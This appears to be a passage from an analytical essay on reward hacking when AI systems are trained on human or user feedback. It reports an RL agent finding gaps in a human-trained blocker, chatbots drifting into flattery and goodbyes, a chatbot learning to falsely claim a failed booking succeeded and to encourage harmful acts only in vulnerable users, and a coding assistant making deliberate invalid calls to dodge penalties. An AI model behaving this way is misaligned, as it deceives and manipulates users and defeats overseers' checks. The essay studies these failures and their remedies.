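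The Blocker stopped every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders, where the catastrophes were simple. In Pong, this held even for an agent that the researchers had previously rewarded for causing them.

Road Runner was harder. The catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, but by dying at the right time, the agent could replay that level and earn more points than on the second. The agent rarely died at first. After 16 million frames, it learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen until the Coyote killed it. The Blocker failed to prevent this, presumably because the position differed from its training examples, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

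The agent did not need to know anything about the Blocker to search for its mistakes. It tried moves at random and repeated the ones that earned reward.

Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the 20,000 frames they had used for training. The retrained Blocker cut the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 for an agent without oversight. This was a large improvement for 20 minutes of work, but it did not eliminate deaths.

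Their estimate of the human time needed is less encouraging:

total time = time per frame × frames per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

As a system behaves better, examples of its remaining failures take longer to find. In Pong, collecting 120 examples of attempted catastrophes took a little over four hours, at 0.8 seconds per frame and one attempt every 166 frames. An agent that had already learned to avoid most catastrophes would attempt one in about 100,000 frames, and collecting the same number of examples would take 110 days.

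A follow-up, *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019), trained a blocker on data from a different kind of agent and raised its accuracy by 20% on average in a small navigation game. But that figure comes from held-out examples, whereas the Road Runner failure appeared only after the agent had spent a long time looking for ways to score.

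### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta trained the Meta AI chatbot to earn Love reactions, the heart emoji that users can add to a reply. Users added one to about 0.1% of messages.

The researchers chose this signal partly because it correlated with users coming back. Users whose share of Love reactions on their first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The analysis controlled for some differences between users, but it can't show that the reactions reflected anything that made people return. Ten points is about a hundred times the usual rate, so a realistic increase in reactions would predict almost no change in retention.

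Meta trained a reward model to predict whether a chatbot reply would get a Love reaction, using a million replies, a tenth of which had one. To test it, Meta had ten versions of the chatbot answer the same 10,000 prompts and compared each version's average predicted score with the change in Love reactions in live tests. The correlation was 0.95, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.80 to 0.99 for ten versions, so the reward model clearly predicted these changes well. But Meta had not trained any of the ten versions directly to get Love reactions.

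Han and colleagues then trained three chatbots that differed only in the weight given to the predicted Love reaction. All three used a weight of 0.7 for the helpfulness reward and 0.3 for the safety reward.

| Weight on Love | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love reactions from real users | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | baseline | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

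The reward model had correctly predicted that users would give more hearts. But users often give a heart at the end of a conversation, so the chatbot learned to end conversations. With the highest weight, it sometimes said goodbye on every turn, even when the user typed only gibberish. Both chatbots trained for Love reactions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

The goodbyes account for very little of the 28% increase in hearts. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. If that held in the live test, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would add only about 2% to total hearts. Most of the increase probably came from a more cheerful tone, since sentiment scores rose and the largest gains were in role play, relationship support and companionship. Filtering out "bye" would have removed the most obvious sign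 of the change but left most of it in place.

Whether the cheerful tone was an improvement depends on who is judging. Someone who wanted company may have liked it, but someone who wanted a problem solved may have preferred the follow-up question. The helpfulness score suggests that annotators would have preferred the baseline, but the 16% figure is hard to interpret because it comes from another reward model, whose scores have no natural zero, and no annotator judged the live conversations.

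Each version answered at least a million prompts, so the baseline's rate of 0.1% means about 1,000 hearts, compared with about 1,280 for the most heavily trained version. The confidence interval is 19% to 37% for the larger gain and 1% to 19% for the smaller one. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one user may have sent many. After a correction for this, the interval for the larger gain would very likely still exclude zero, but the interval for the smaller gain might not.

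### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a more serious failure with a similar signal. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it started restoring the previous version the next day.

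The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changes to a reward can each look harmless when tested alone but together make training favour flattery. In a made-up example, the primary reward gives an honest reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, and three planned changes each add 0.15 to the flattering reply. The honest reply still scores higher with any one change (1.0 to 0.75) or any two (1.0 to 0.9). With all three, the flattering reply scores 1.05 and training starts to favour it.

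OpenAI's tests before launch mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But the company judged that trial partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down, the same kind of feedback it had just added to training. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the update based on the positive signals from users.

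The company has since said it will block a launch over such behaviour even if the user tests look good. This change is sensible because the testers' unease was the only evidence that didn't depend on whether users were pleased.

OpenAI published this account on 2 May, days after the rollback, and called it an early assessment. It reports no experiment that separates the effect of the thumbs reward from that of the other changes, so the reward may have been the main cause or a smaller one that was enough only in combination with the others.

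### Version 12 of Meta's chat characters

Nie and colleagues give figures for a milder case, in which the reward models disagreed. Before launching a new version of a chatbot, they measure its *win rate*, or how often a reward model prefers its replies to the previous version's. Successful versions usually had win rates between 50% and 65%.

For version 12, the win rate reached 70.7% when scored by the reward model for user traffic, but fell to 43.7% when scored by the one for internal traffic, which comes from conversations with staff and contractors. In the live test, depth of engagement fell by 2.9% and breadth stayed about the same. The previous version had raised depth by 18.2%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the chatbot towards replies that were too rare in the reward model's training data for it to score them reliably.

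Version 12 also used far too many emojis, but version 11 had a similar spike and did very well with users, so emojis alone don't explain the failure. The reward model also wasn't the only source of emojis, so a team that corrects only the reward model can miss part of the cause. In a separate experiment, the researchers removed every emoji from the text before the reward model scored it. The chatbot's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per reply over 120 training steps, apparently because it copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

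Meta now aims for a win rate of about 60% and treats anything above 65%, or a large gap between the two reward models, as a warning. Versions 13 to 15 stayed within these limits and engagement rose again, including an 11.2% gain in depth for version 14. The team also changed its annotation guidelines and its mix of training data after version 12, so the limits may explain only part of the improvement. The 65% figure is based on a single clear failure, so I wouldn't assume it suits another product.

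### Learning to manipulate the users who allow it

Goodbyes and emojis are fairly harmless ways to please people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether the same kind of training could produce seriously harmful behaviour. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot with ordinary safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model.

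In one test, the chatbot tried to book a ticket but the booking tool failed. The simulated user couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another test, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drug use, and rewarded it for agreeing. The chatbot learned to encourage them. Both behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training.

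Real users would not all reward such encouragement, so Williams and colleagues made only 2% of the therapy users reward it. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged only them, while giving the other 98% suitable advice. If the chatbot had to treat everyone alike, honest advice would earn more reward because it would please far more people. But a chatbot that can tell users apart earns even more by giving each group the response it rewards.

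Average scores can easily miss behaviour that affects 2% of users. The chatbot trained with 2% vulnerable users scored no worse on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity than it did before training.

The descriptions of vulnerable users hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, which made them fairly easy to target, but Williams and colleagues report that the result held without these hints. A bigger limitation is that the users were simulated. The experiment shows what training can do if some people reward harmful replies, but not how many real people would, or how strongly. The chatbots are also old and small by the standards of late 2026. A more capable chatbot would probably be better at telling users apart, though it may start with stronger safety training.

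### Products that retrain on their users

Several companies now train on user behaviour continually. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company Cursor updates its coding assistant, Composer, as often as every five hours. Cursor turns users' reactions into rewards, retrains the model and runs tests before releasing the new version. In a live comparison, the assistant's edits were 2.3% more likely to stay in the user's code, and users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied messages.

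Composer also found two ways to cheat. One exploited Cursor's practice of discarding examples in which the assistant made an invalid tool call, such as a garbled request to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then got no penalty. This is censoring again, but here the system being judged chose which examples were discarded. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

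Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the share of replies with edits was falling and changed the reward. Meta's thumbs-up model had the opposite fault and discouraged clarifying questions, so how often a chatbot asks questions may depend more on its reward than on what users need.

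Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating easier to catch, because people trying to get work done notice when they don't get what they need. That seems right for much of programming, where broken code soon causes trouble. The argument is less convincing for a flattering chatbot, whose users may never find out that the advice was bad. Mistakes that surface months later, such as security holes, are also unlikely to affect a reward that Cursor usually collects within an hour.

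Cursor had already used the same approach for its autocomplete. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes training it on which suggestions programmers accept, using a service that handles over 400 million requests a day. Outside programming, *AIGQ* (2026) describes a system that suggests searches on the homepage of Taobao, the Chinese shopping site, and retrains every day on clicks. Over 30 days, the system as a whole raised orders by 10.3% and the share of users who returned within a week by 3.7%. A separate ten-day test of daily retraining reported a rise in clicks, but the training rewarded clicks, so the test can't show whether they remained a good proxy.

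A higher reward may also bring no benefit. *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026) reports that training a recommender raised some reward-model scores but had no significant effect on the main engagement measures in a two-week live test.

Live tests also have a weakness, because users adapt to the system. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that a model can improve its results by getting users to send it easier requests. Suppose a chatbot succeeds on 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones, and users ask equal numbers of each. Its success rate is 70%. If it handles hard questions so unpleasantly that they fall to a fifth of the total, its success rate rises to 82%, even though it is no better at either kind. A company can check for this by testing the old and new versions on the same questions.

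### Comparing the remedies

No experiment has compared the main remedies on the same product, so the evidence for each comes from a different setting.

The best direct evidence is for giving the proxy a small weight, because Meta randomly assigned users to chatbots that differed only in that weight. Cutting it from 0.3 to 0.1 left about a third of the gain in Love reactions and a quarter of the loss in helpfulness. But it also left about 60% of the increase in goodbyes and most of the drop in follow-up questions. Side effects don't all shrink in proportion to the weight, so the company has to measure each one.

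Nie and colleagues went further and used user signals only to rank the candidate replies from which the next chatbot learns. Ranking can only pick from what the chatbot already writes, which limits how much each round can change, but the changes compound over repeated rounds. Suppose 0.72% of replies say goodbye, and the ranking always prefers a goodbye. The best of four candidates then says goodbye 1 − (1 − 0.0072)⁴, or about 2.8%, of the time. If each new chatbot learns to match the rate in its training replies, the share rises to 11% after two rounds and 37% after three. In practice other scores would restrain this growth, but ranking is safer mainly because it applies less pressure. Meta reports no test that isolates the effect of ranking.

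A constraint might work better than a weighted sum, in which enough charm can make up for a less helpful answer. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding Love reactions only when the helpfulness score is already high, but they haven't tested this. Williams and colleagues tested something similar, using GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, to reject harmful conversations before training. This often reduced harmful behaviour, but in the booking test the chatbot switched from lying about the failed booking to talking users out of booking at all, which GPT-4o-mini was less likely to reject. Adding ordinary safety examples worked less well. Even when they made up three quarters of the training data, they did little to reduce the harm, though they improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests.

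Another constraint limits training to cases where the reward model seems reliable. *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* reports better live results after adding this constraint to its recommender. The two versions ran in separate tests in different weeks, each against its own control group, so the comparison is only suggestive.

A second reward model is more useful as a warning than as another reward. The two models at Meta scored version 12 very differently, and a company can see such a gap before launch. This works only if the models make different mistakes. Two models trained on the same hearts would both have scored the goodbyes highly. The second model also becomes less useful if the team keeps adjusting the chatbot until both models score it well, because the team is then training against both.

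Fresh labels on the new behaviour address the cause most directly, since they show how the overseer rates replies that the old reward model had never seen. Nie and colleagues' retrained reward models regained most of their lost accuracy on each new batch, which shows that fresh labels repair the reward model, but not that they would have prevented version 12. Annotators have another advantage over users, because a chatbot usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its reply and so can't tailor its flattery to that person.

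A large change can be detected with a modest number of comparisons. Suppose the overseer reads pairs of replies from the old and new chatbots without knowing which is which. About 150 random pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting that the overseer prefers the new chatbot only 40% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. But only about three of those pairs would come from the 2% of users in Williams and colleagues' experiment. To find out how the chatbot treats them, the company would need a separate sample of conversations with people who seem lonely, dependent or in distress.
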